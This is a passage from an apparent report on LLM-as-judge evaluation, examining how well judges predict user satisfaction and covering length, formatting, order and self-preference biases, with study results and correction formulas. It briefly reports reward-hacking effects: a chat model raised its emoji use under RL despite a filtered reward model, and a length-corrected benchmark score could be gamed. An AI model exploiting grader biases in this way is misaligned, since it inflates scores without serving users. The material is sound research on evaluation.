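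Nie and colleagues studied how such disagreement affects a measurement. They had three annotators choose the more engaging reply in each of a set of pairs from user traffic on Meta's social chat model. They then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, all labels, including conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. Some models scored each reply separately (pointwise), and others read both replies together (pairwise). The table gives the share of annotators' choices that the models predicted correctly, with the range across the three versions of the training data.

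| Reward model | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, before training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Pointwise, after training | 58.9–60.2% | 70.6–71.0% |
| Pairwise, before training | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Pairwise, after training | 60.6–61.5% | 72.1–72.9% |

Tested against single labels, the trained pointwise models looked barely better than the untrained one, and the pairwise models gained about two points. On unanimous pairs, the gains were about 4 to 6 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy to show whether a reward model has improved. Single labels were still good enough for training, since models trained on them did about as well on the unanimous pairs as models trained on unanimous labels.

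When annotators disagree about which reply is more engaging, some of the disagreement is probably noise, such as when one misreads the conversation or clicks the wrong button. Some probably reflects a difference in taste, such as when one enjoys teasing and another finds it rude. Dropping the disputed pairs removes both kinds of disagreement.

A win rate measured only on prompts where annotators are unanimous can be a poor forecast of what users as a whole prefer. Suppose annotators compare two versions of a model on 1,000 prompts and are unanimous on 300, of which the new version wins 200, or 67%. Suppose also that users agree with the annotators on those 300, but that 45% of users prefer the new version on the other 700, where tastes differ. The new version then wins $200 + 315 = 515$ of 1,000 comparisons among users, or 51.5%. Unanimous pairs are useful for checking whether a judge can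 detect an obvious difference, but a forecast of user preference has to include the disputed pairs.

### Judges against users

The most favourable comparison with users is also from 2023. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, typed a question of their own, received answers from two unnamed models and voted for one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with more than 80% of 3,000 such votes. Unlike annotators, these voters knew what they had wanted from their questions. Agreement was again higher when the models differed more, and the models of that period differed far more than two versions of one product do.

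Results from a working product are less encouraging. Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace, has an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about products by drawing on past answers to similar questions. In *Whom to Trust?*, Türkmen and Keleş (2026) collected about 150,000 interactions that shoppers had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those who chose thumbs down could also select one of four reasons. The judges received the question, the retrieved material, the assistant's instructions and its answer, along with ten worked examples, and had to give the same kind of verdict as the shoppers.

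| | Rated satisfied | Agreement with shoppers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 77.2% | | |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 |

Labelling every shopper satisfied would have agreed with 77.2% of them, more than any of the judges did. Claude 4 Sonnet's estimate of the overall satisfaction rate was within two points of the true rate, but largely because its errors cancelled out. The published rates imply that it caught about 42% of the dissatisfied shoppers, and that more than half of those it marked as dissatisfied had pressed thumbs up.

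Cancelling errors matter less to a developer who only needs to know which of two versions pleases more people. For that purpose, a judge's satisfaction rate has to rise and fall with the users' rate. Türkmen and Keleş did not compare versions of the assistant, but they did break the ratings down by type of interaction, and the differences between types give a rough idea of how well the judges would do. In percentage points, the satisfaction rate changed as follows:

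| Change in type of interaction | Shoppers | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From relevant to weakly relevant retrieved material | −18.5 | −34.3 | −34.5 | −30.6 | −39.0 |
| From questions about a product to questions about a seller | −13.0 | −2.3 | −6.1 | −7.2 | −11.8 |
| From factual questions to commands | −3.8 | −1.7 | −1.4 | +8.2 | +10.8 |

All four judges got the direction of the two larger changes right, though often not the size. Two of them got the direction of the smallest change wrong, probably because of the judging prompt. Some shoppers write to the assistant as if it were the seller, with requests such as "send red color". The prompt has the judges reward an apology and "I don't know" as the correct reply, but that reply may not have satisfied the shoppers.

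The judges also gave different reasons for dissatisfaction than shoppers did. Among unhappy shoppers who gave a reason, 62% chose "insufficient or incomplete", 16% "unclear" and 14% "misleading or incorrect". The judges attributed between 39% and 62% of their negative verdicts to misleading or incorrect answers and under 1% to unclear ones. A team that followed the judges would work on factual errors, even though most of the shoppers who gave a reason wanted fuller answers.

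Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) watched users more closely in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. They built a *deep-research* tool, which searches scientific papers and writes a report on a question. It first inferred a profile of each researcher from papers they had chosen, then suggested ways to tailor the report. Twenty-one computer scientists each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview, and said what they liked and disliked as they worked. They were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 items they judged.

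The team read the rest and found nine common faults that its offline measures had not covered. For instance, the tool inflated people's expertise, or suggested focusing a report so narrowly that it would leave out what the researcher wanted. The team then tested whether judges could have found these faults if asked to look for them. For each fault, it grouped each output that a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one as similar in style as possible. Four judges received what the user had seen, a definition of the fault and six examples, and predicted whether the user was satisfied.

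None of the judges did significantly better than always answering "satisfied", which is right about two thirds of the time because there were two liked outputs for each disliked one. The test was hard by design. It was also small, because the disliked outputs had to be divided among nine faults, so a judge with modest skill could have failed it. More worked examples made little difference, though Balepur and colleagues say that another prompt, or a model trained on more data, might do better.

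A very small pilot, with five users, gives a more direct contrast between judge and users. In the offline tests, a judge given an invented user's profile preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones in over 90% of comparisons, but the five real users liked both kinds about equally.

The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* had more participants and many more ratings than the deep-research interviews. In it, 90 people talked with an assistant in Chinese about planning recipes, gifts, trips or a course of study, and rated 6,474 of its replies. Scores from judges given no information about the user correlated with those ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. These judges all ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, so a stronger judge might have done better.

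The same small model did much better once it had information about the user, and the correlation rose to 0.36. The model compared replies the user had rated 3 with those rated 4, and replies rated 4 with those rated 5, in other kinds of task, and noted what made the difference. It then used these notes to score new replies, and a final step adjusted the scores to the user's usual range. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the correlation was 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, still far below the 0.85 that judges achieved against annotators in *GAUGE*.

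Much of the gain seems to come from knowing how a person uses the scale. A method that reused the user's rating of a similar earlier reply reached 0.33, well ahead of every judge that lacked this history. Some people rarely give a 5 and others almost always do, and a judge can't infer which kind of rater the user is from the text of one conversation.

This makes the low correlations less damaging for comparisons between versions. If the same mix of strict and generous raters sees both versions, their habits affect both averages equally and cancel out. Chatbot Arena removes these habits by having each voter choose between two answers, which may be one reason judges did better there. Differences in taste don't cancel out as easily. If a new version gives shorter answers, the effect on average satisfaction depends on how many users wanted shorter answers, and a judge without that information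 has to guess how many did.

### What the user knows

In all three recent studies, users had information that neither a judge nor an annotator could find in the conversation. Users know why they asked. If a user asks for a week's vegetarian menu, a judge or annotator can check that it has no meat and covers seven days, but only the user knows that she cooked four of the dishes last week and that her oven is broken. Users also know what they understood before reading the answer, and often whether the advice worked.

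Users also have expectations of a model before they use it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which presented models to participants under different descriptions, concludes that people's ratings reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. If so, a product announcement could change user satisfaction even if the answers stayed the same, and a judge that reads only the answers would not detect the change.

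Sometimes the judge has more information than the user. At Trendyol, the judges could see when the retrieved material didn't support an answer, while the shopper saw only the answer. Where the material was weak, shoppers were satisfied 61% of the time, while the judges' rates ranged from 35% to 53%. Türkmen and Keleş consider the shoppers' ratings unreliable here. They probably are unreliable as assessments of accuracy, but a shopper can still be satisfied with a wrong answer until they discover the error.

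Annotators usually work from the same text and written guidelines as the LLM judge. Better guidelines can therefore increase agreement between judges and annotators without increasing the agreement of either with users.

### Combining the two agreements

Developers who know how well a judge matches annotators, and have some idea how well annotators match users, may want to combine the two figures. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the annotators', and the annotators' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the users'. The correlation between judge and users can then be anywhere in the range

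$$r_{JA}\,r_{AU} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JA}^2)(1-r_{AU}^2)} = 0.8 \times 0.5 \pm \sqrt{0.36 \times 0.75} = 0.40 \pm 0.52,$$

which runs from about −0.12 to 0.92.

The middle value, 0.40, holds if the judge and the users share nothing beyond what the annotators also pick up. Near the top of the range, the judge responds to qualities that users care about and annotators miss. Near the bottom, the judge agrees with annotators mainly about things that users don't value, or even dislike. A rubric that rewards the assistant for declining, like Trendyol's, could lead to a low value if annotators also followed it.

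Even if a judge's scores correlate positively with annotators' ratings, and annotators' ratings with users', the judge's scores are guaranteed to correlate positively with users' ratings only if the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. If the judge's correlation with annotators is 0.8, the annotators' correlation with users must be above 0.6. Developers can rarely check this, because they seldom have annotators' and users' ratings of the same conversations. Narayanan examined 13 public resources for validating judges and found that few provide separate ratings of the same items from even two groups of annotators.

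Measuring the judge against users directly is more informative and requires no annotators. If 400 randomly chosen users rated their own conversations and the judge's correlation with their ratings were 0.40, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.32 to 0.48, much narrower than the range from −0.12 to 0.92.

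## Judges' preference for long and heavily formatted answers

A judge has a *length preference* if making an answer longer without adding substance makes the judge more likely to pick it. It has a *style preference* if its verdict changes when someone changes only how the answer looks or sounds, for instance by turning a paragraph into bullet points, bolding words or adding emojis.

A judge that picks the longer of two answers may be picking it for its extra content rather than its length. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and a short reply says to boil equal parts of water and white vinegar, wait an hour and rinse. A fuller reply adds that she should then boil fresh water once and throw it away, or her next cup of tea will taste of vinegar. If a judge prefers the fuller reply, the extra advice may be the reason. But a judge has a length preference if it picks a padded reply over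 the short one, such as a reply that repeats her question, gives the same instructions twice and wishes her luck.

Successive versions of a chat model often give answers that differ in length and formatting, and the judge's preferences then directly affect the win rate. Those preferences do no harm when they favour neither version. In *AudioJudge* (2025), all the models tested as judges of spoken answers preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal. This did not distort their ranking of the competing systems, because equally rated pairs made up only about 20% of the data and the preference for length did not favour any particular system.

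### How researchers measure it

The most direct method is a *padding test* or, for style, a *reformatting test*:

1. Take an answer and make a second copy with the same content that is longer, or that uses more markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bullets and bold type in most chat windows).
2. Show the judge both copies, in both orders, and let it call a tie.
3. Take the share of verdicts for the padded or reformatted copy and subtract the share for the plain one.

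A neutral judge scores 0, and a judge that always picks the embellished copy scores 1. If there are no ties, a score of 0.5 means the judge chose the embellished copy 75% of the time.

Keeping the content completely fixed is hard, since a model that pads an answer may add an example or drop a qualification. The score also depends on the test material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured judges' preference for markdown by putting a bullet in front of an answer, and it warns that the score varies with the length of the text after the bullet. To get a usable score, a developer should therefore run the test on answers as long as the product's own.

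A method that takes less work uses answers that models have already written and measures the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the difference in length, or fits a regression. This can overstate or understate the judge's preference for length. If the longer answers in the sample are also more complete, a judge with no preference for length will seem to have one. If they ramble, the judge's penalty for rambling may cancel out its preference for length.

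Researchers can also compare how often a judge and a group of people choose the longer answer in the same pairs. Subtracting the people's rate from the judge's removes any preference for fuller answers that they share and leaves the judge's excess preference for length. This difference is the most useful figure for a developer interested in user satisfaction, as long as the people resemble the product's users.

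### The early findings

In their 2023 work on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. Human raters had similar weaknesses in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, where crowdworkers, experts and language models compared deliberately flawed answers. They rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

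Judges' preference for length is also easy to exploit. AlpacaEval is a public benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Its designers did not control for length at first, because human raters had shown a similar preference. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

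Dubois and colleagues then estimated what the win rates would have been if both sides' answers had been the same length. The range shrank to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the gain was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Chatbot Arena's voters also prefer longer answers. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added four features to the regression behind its rankings: length, and the numbers of lists, headings and bold elements. On a common scale, length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold type 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for length. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh,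 Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth.

These results led researchers to ask whether judges were rewarding anything besides style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of models' behaviour and found no correlation. A better judge score is therefore poor evidence of improvement on those measures. Judges may still measure satisfaction, since users may enjoy an answer that scores poorly on a factual test.

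### How large the effect is in newer judges

Different methods give very different estimates of judges' bias, sometimes for the same judge. Norman and colleagues report the most reassuring result. They tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, and found that the correlation between verdict and length difference on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that length bias has become small.

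*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used padding and reformatting tests on five judges from 2024 and 2025 and got much larger figures. The padded answers were about 2.8 times as long as the originals. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people instead. Its 15 annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and twelve judges assessed the same pairs. The table compares some of the results.

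| Judge | Score for padding (Soumik) | Score for markdown (Soumik) | Longer answer chosen, compared with people (Mikhailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | +2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | – |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | +6.6 points |
| GPT-5 | – | – | +3.7 points |

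Llama 3.3 70B's judgments had one of the lowest correlations with answer length in Norman and colleagues' study, at 0.001, but the model strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's. So a near-zero correlation on existing answers doesn't mean that padding won't affect a judge. Such a low correlation is also odd, because longer answers to the same question are often slightly more complete, so even a fair judge should show some correlation.

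The padding test and the comparison with people don't rank judges the same way either. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored unpadded answers in the padding test, yet it chose the longer answer more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored padded answers but chose longer answers only a little more often than people did. With 50 padded pairs per judge, the margin of error on Soumik's scores could be as much as 0.28, so the small negative scores may be noise. The difference between the methods probably matters as well, since a judge can penalize repetition and still overvalue extra detail.

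The markdown scores are the largest in the table. If there were no ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.76 would mean that it chose the formatted copy 88% of the time. The formatted copy may have been easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers in general like, but the gap between them and most of the LLM judges is wide.

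In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, people preferred the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9% on average. Ten of the twelve judges chose it more often than people did. The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were small models that often failed to return a valid verdict. The gap between judges and people also varied by language. People preferred the longer answer about 54% of the time in English but 77% in Hindi, where the judges on average chose it slightly less often than people did. A developer whose users write in several languages can't assume that the gap is the same in each.

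When annotators called a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A preference for length influences verdicts most when the answers are similar in quality, as they often are between successive versions of one product.

Several other recent results fall between these extremes:

- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the team held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won about 57%.
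- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, doubling an answer's length went with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' ranking. In conversations of six turns, it went with a rise of 3 places. These figures allow for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation, but not for what the extra text contained.
- *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave judges that handle images as well as text a wordier answer with the same meaning as the original. They were more vulnerable to wordiness than to a change in the order of the answers.

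These percentages are hard to interpret, as the summaries show. Shortening a text removes facts as well as padding, so part of the fall from 74% to 57% may reflect changes in content. Once lengths were nearly equal, winning summaries were on average only about one word longer than losing ones, which can hardly explain a 57% win rate by itself. More likely, the models that wrote slightly longer summaries also wrote slightly better ones.

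*DSArena* (2026) compares AI-written reports on data analysis. It had three recent judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, assess 500 pairs of reports on which people had voted. People and judges differed little over word count, but people had a stronger preference than the judges for reports with more pages and more visual content. In one case, the user chose the report with better charts, while all three judges chose the other, two of them citing its sounder statistics.

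The comparisons with people suggest that strong judges from 2025 choose longer answers about three to seven percentage points more often than people do, while the newer judges in *DSArena* differed little from people over word count. Weaker judges can exceed people by about ten points. For formatting, the best evidence comes from models more than a year old, most of which showed a large effect. A developer using a newer judge would have to repeat the reformatting test, which takes only a few hundred calls to the model.

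### Where the taste may come from

One proposed cause is that judges learn this preference from people. Developers train most chat models on human preferences, and people often prefer longer and more cheerful answers, so a judge built on such a model may prefer them too. Arena, which now operates Chatbot Arena, analyzed the site's votes and found that answers with a very positive tone won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones.

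Nie and colleagues tried to keep a preference for long and heavily formatted answers out of the reward model for Meta's social chat model. Before training it, they filtered pairs of replies by how much the two differed in length, number of emojis and other features. They also compared the replies annotators chose with those they rejected, looking for stock phrases or formatting that were more common in the chosen replies.

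Training on preferences can't fully explain why judges prefer longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a study of answers to scientific questions, judges built on Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, but Skywork, the only reward model in the comparison and so the one trained most directly on preferences, had a negligible length preference. In a variant of the set-up designed to remove length bias, the judges gave the same verdict as before at least 97% of the time.

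Pretraining text may also contribute to judges' preference for formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points out that much of the web's best technical and educational writing comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. A developer who selects training text for quality therefore also selects for markdown, and a model could learn to associate the two. It is plausible that this association also affects how models judge, but the paper is about how they write and did not test this.

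Many rubrics also list completeness as a criterion, which may favour longer answers because each extra paragraph is another chance to meet it, but this explanation doesn't fit Mikhailov and colleagues' results very well. On their closest criterion to completeness, whether an answer fulfilled the user's request, judges and people favoured longer answers almost equally, at 66.8% and 65.4%. The judges' preference for longer answers exceeded people's by more than 6 points on each of naturalness, truthfulness and safety, although annotators had called a tie on safety in about 95% of cases. A general good impression of longer answers apparently affected the judges' verdicts on criteria where length shouldn't matter.

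A judge is more likely to rely on appearance when it can't easily check the substance. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested this with answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. Judges that favoured informativeness reached an accuracy above 65%, mainly because the more informative answer was usually correct. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that it was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

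*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness with text in JEV, a fast and cheap judge. JEV came within about three points of OpenAI's GPT-6 on ordinary comparisons but trailed it by 13.5 points when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. If that is typical, stronger judges resist style partly because they can tell that the elaborate answer is wrong. That ability would help less in social chat, where a reply about a break-up has no correct answer to check against.

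Even judges that prefer padded answers can recognise an incomplete one. Soumik included 25 pairs in which one answer stopped partway through. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had shown no preference for padding. Treating every vote for a longer answer as bias would have counted these correct verdicts as errors.

### Correcting a win rate for length

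The usual correction is a logistic regression, which both Dubois and colleagues and LMSYS use. In its simplest form,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{win}) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = q + b\,\Delta,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the new model's answer wins, $q$ is the difference in quality, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, and $b$ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal lengths.

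LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, because twenty extra tokens hardly matter when answers have 500 tokens but double an answer of 20. It then standardises the result so that one unit is one standard deviation. If the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, a gap of one unit means that one answer is about two thirds longer than the other.

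Suppose a new version wins 580 of 1,000 comparisons, its answers are one unit longer than the old version's, and $b$ is 0.25. The correction then goes as follows:

1. Convert the win rate to a logit: $\ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.323$.
2. Subtract the part due to length: $0.323 - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.073$.
3. Convert back to a probability: $1/(1+e^{-0.073}) = 0.518$.

The correction lowers the win rate from 58% to about 52%. The 95% interval ran from roughly 55% to 61% before the correction, so the new version looked clearly better. The corrected interval runs from about 49% to 55%, even if the developer knows $b$ exactly, so the two versions may be equally good.

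The result is sensitive to $b$, which is uncertain. The value 0.25 is close to LMSYS's coefficient for length, which describes Chatbot Arena voters. A developer's own judge may respond more or less strongly than those voters. The corrected win rate would be about 56% if $b$ were 0.10 and about 48% if it were 0.40.

A developer can estimate $b$ from its own verdicts only if the length gap varies across prompts. The regression can then compare the new version's results on prompts where its answers are much longer with its results where the lengths are about the same. If the new version's answers are longer by the same proportion on every prompt, a regression cannot separate the judge's preference for length from a real improvement. In that case, the developer can vary length without changing the model by instructing a single model to be brief or detailed, as Dubois and colleagues did.

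Their figures suggest that shorter and longer answers may need different treatment. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its score by 0.59 on the logit scale, while asking for brevity lowered the score by 1.21. Part of the larger drop may be justified, since a brief answer can leave out something the user needed. A single $b$ can't separate the effect of missing content from a bias against short text.

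Dubois and colleagues also found that the correction could be gamed. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set won 3.7% of comparisons before correction and 25.9% after it, because the regression attributed the losses to short length. Adding a penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%. Something similar could happen by accident if a new version gives terse, useless replies to hard prompts, since the correction would attribute some of the resulting losses to length.

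Developers can instead make the answers equally long before the judge scores them. Zarei and colleagues used a program to count the words in each summary and tell the model how far it was from the target, repeating this until the summary fitted. They needed the loop because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, were within 10% of the target length. But a developer who does this is scoring rewritten answers, not the ones users receive.

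### When users want the longer answer

Users may like the extra length that every method of length control corrects for. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their correction assumes one wants to compare models as if they wrote equally long answers. But users will get the answers at their actual length, and if they find the longer ones more satisfying, reducing a win rate from 58% to 52% removes a real improvement from the score.

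There is some evidence that people also prefer longer answers. Chatbot Arena's voters and most of Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators favoured them, and dissatisfied users of Trendyol's shopping assistant complained most often that its answers were insufficient or incomplete. But the voters and annotators weren't using a product as they ordinarily would. Someone who sees two answers side by side can notice what the shorter one lacks, whereas an ordinary user sees only one answer and has to read all of it. Side-by-side votes may therefore overstate how much length adds to everyday satisfaction.

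Some automatic metrics make the opposite error and penalize information that users want. *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge*, a short post by a practitioner, describes a question-answering system that an automatic metric rated as only 55% correct, even though users preferred it more than 70% of the time. The metric compared each answer with a reference and counted any additional fact as an error. An answer that contained all three facts from the reference and three other true facts would have had half its facts marked wrong.

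The team replaced this metric with one that sorts answers into four groups: equivalent to the reference, consistent but less complete, consistent but with extra information, and inconsistent. Measured accuracy rose to 78% on the same answers. The post gives no sample sizes, so the figures are only an illustration. A length correction would have increased the original metric's error, because that metric already undervalued fuller answers.

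A developer can keep the part of the length effect that users share by measuring it for both judge and users. Let $b_J$ be the judge's coefficient and $b_U$ the users' coefficient, which the developer could estimate from users' votes on the same kind of pairs. The correction then subtracts only the judge's excess:

$$\operatorname{logit} P_{\text{corrected}} = \operatorname{logit} P_J - (b_J - b_U)\,\Delta.$$

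If $b_J$ is 0.25 and $b_U$ is 0.15, the 58% win rate falls to about 56% instead of 52%. If users favor long answers more than the judge does, the corrected win rate rises above 58%.

Votes on existing answers still can't show whether users like length itself or the information that tends to come with it. For example, LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown. A suitable trial would randomly assign users to one of three versions of the same model, which would give ordinary answers, answers with more useful detail, or answers padded to the same length as the detailed ones. Users would then say how well the assistant had met their needs.

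If only the detailed answers raised satisfaction, the developer should reward detail and correct for padding. If padding raised satisfaction just as much, users would be responding to length itself, and a judge that also preferred longer answers would be measuring satisfaction correctly. If neither version raised satisfaction above the ordinary one, users would not share the judge's preference for length, and the full correction would be right. The same design would work for markdown or emojis.

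### Why hiding the style from the grader may not be enough

Developers who suspect that a grader favors formatting might strip it from answers before scoring them. Meta tried something similar with emojis when training its social chat model with reinforcement learning. In this training, the chat model writes replies to fixed conversations, a reward model scores them, and each step makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text the reward model received, so it could not reward them directly. Average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

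Nie and colleagues conclude that the chat model picked up the habit from the conversations themselves. A language model continues the text it is given and tends to copy the style of earlier turns. The reward model's input no longer included the emojis in those turns, but the chat model's input did. The team therefore started cleaning up training prompts as well as checking the reward model, and used rule-based counts to catch style changes.

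A second run with emojis also removed from the chat model's prompts would have made the experiment more conclusive, but Nie and colleagues don't report one. Copying from the prompts explains why the model used emojis at all, but it doesn't fully explain why their use more than doubled, since the prompts didn't change. Perhaps the reward model favoured the excitable wording that usually accompanies emojis, and the chat model used more emojis as it adopted that wording. If so, removing emojis from the reward model's input left part of the style preference in place.

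The result concerns a reward model used in training, so it doesn't measure a prompted judge's preferences. But copying also affects offline scoring, because another model may have written the earlier turns of the conversations the candidate answers. If those turns are full of emojis, the candidate may use more of them than it would after its own replies. In live use, the earlier replies are its own, so a small habit can grow from turn to turn. A test that scores a single reply won't detect that growth.

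## Other judge errors and how to correct for them

Besides a bias toward long and heavily formatted answers, LLM judges have other errors that can distort a comparison between two versions. A developer can reduce some of these errors by changing how it runs the judge, but needs human labels to remove the rest.

### Answer order

A judge has an *order preference* if its verdict depends on which answer it reads first. Norman and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. If a developer always put the new version's answer in the position Gemini 2.5 Flash favours, the new version would win about 62% of comparisons against an equally good rival.

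Soumik also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and found order effects of at most 0.04 in all five judges, far smaller than their preference for markdown. The two studies used different prompts and test pairs, so developers have to measure the effect in their own set-up.

Running each pair in both orders cancels the judge's average preference for one position, but it doesn't produce a usable verdict on the pairs that the judge decides by position. In Norman and colleagues' data, the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder collection in which one answer is objectively correct. Each such pair counts as half a win for each version, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If 17% of pairs flip and the new version wins 60% of the others, its measured win rate is 58.3%.

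### The judge's own answers and those of its relatives

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. A judge may also score its own answers highly because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as the gap between the judge's score for its own answer and a trusted outside judgment of the same answer.

*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own family. Newer judges still modestly favour their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, analysed 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found that the judges were less likely to call an answer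 unacceptable if it came from their own family.

Hiding the model's name from the judges hardly helps. It removed only about 8% of the bias on the medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. The judges apparently preferred answers like the ones they would write, whether or not they knew which model wrote them.

A judge's preference for models from its own family should largely cancel out when both versions of a product come from that family. It may not cancel out if the developer switches the product to a different base model or trains the new version on text the judge generated. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even outside their family.

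### Bunched scores

Judges that score on a scale often use only part of it. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies found scores pulled towards the middle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges compressed the scale when scoring essays that people had also scored.

Scores can also bunch near the top. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score answers one at a time from 1 to 5, then checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score. With Llama 70B as the judge, the preferred answer scored higher in 50.1% of pairs, or 92.6% if ties count as correct, so 42.5% of pairs were tied. When the scores differed, the preferred answer got the higher one about 87% of the time.

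Score compression alone shrinks a difference without changing its direction. Rounding hides small improvements when a judge gives nearly every answer a 4. Pairwise judging avoids this because the judge only has to pick the better answer.

### A new judge or a new prompt

A score can move although the chat model hasn't changed, because the developer has replaced the judge or edited its prompt. Norman and colleagues' results for three generations of OpenAI models show how uneven the effects are:

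| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Order preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 8.3 points |

The newer judges were much better at recognising a correct answer, no better at matching people's preferences, and more sensitive to order. Changes in procedure also affect how judges score. One of nine debiasing strategies Soumik tested raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores depended somewhat on the order of the rubric's entries and heavily on the mark attached to a reference answer in the prompt.

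A developer should therefore never compare last month's score from one judge with this month's from another, but should keep the old chat model's answers and regrade them alongside the new ones. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, so this is worth doing even when the judge's name is the same.

### Consistent and still wrong

Many teams check a judge by running it twice on the same answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested how useful that check is. GPT-2, a small model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and two locally run judges each scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

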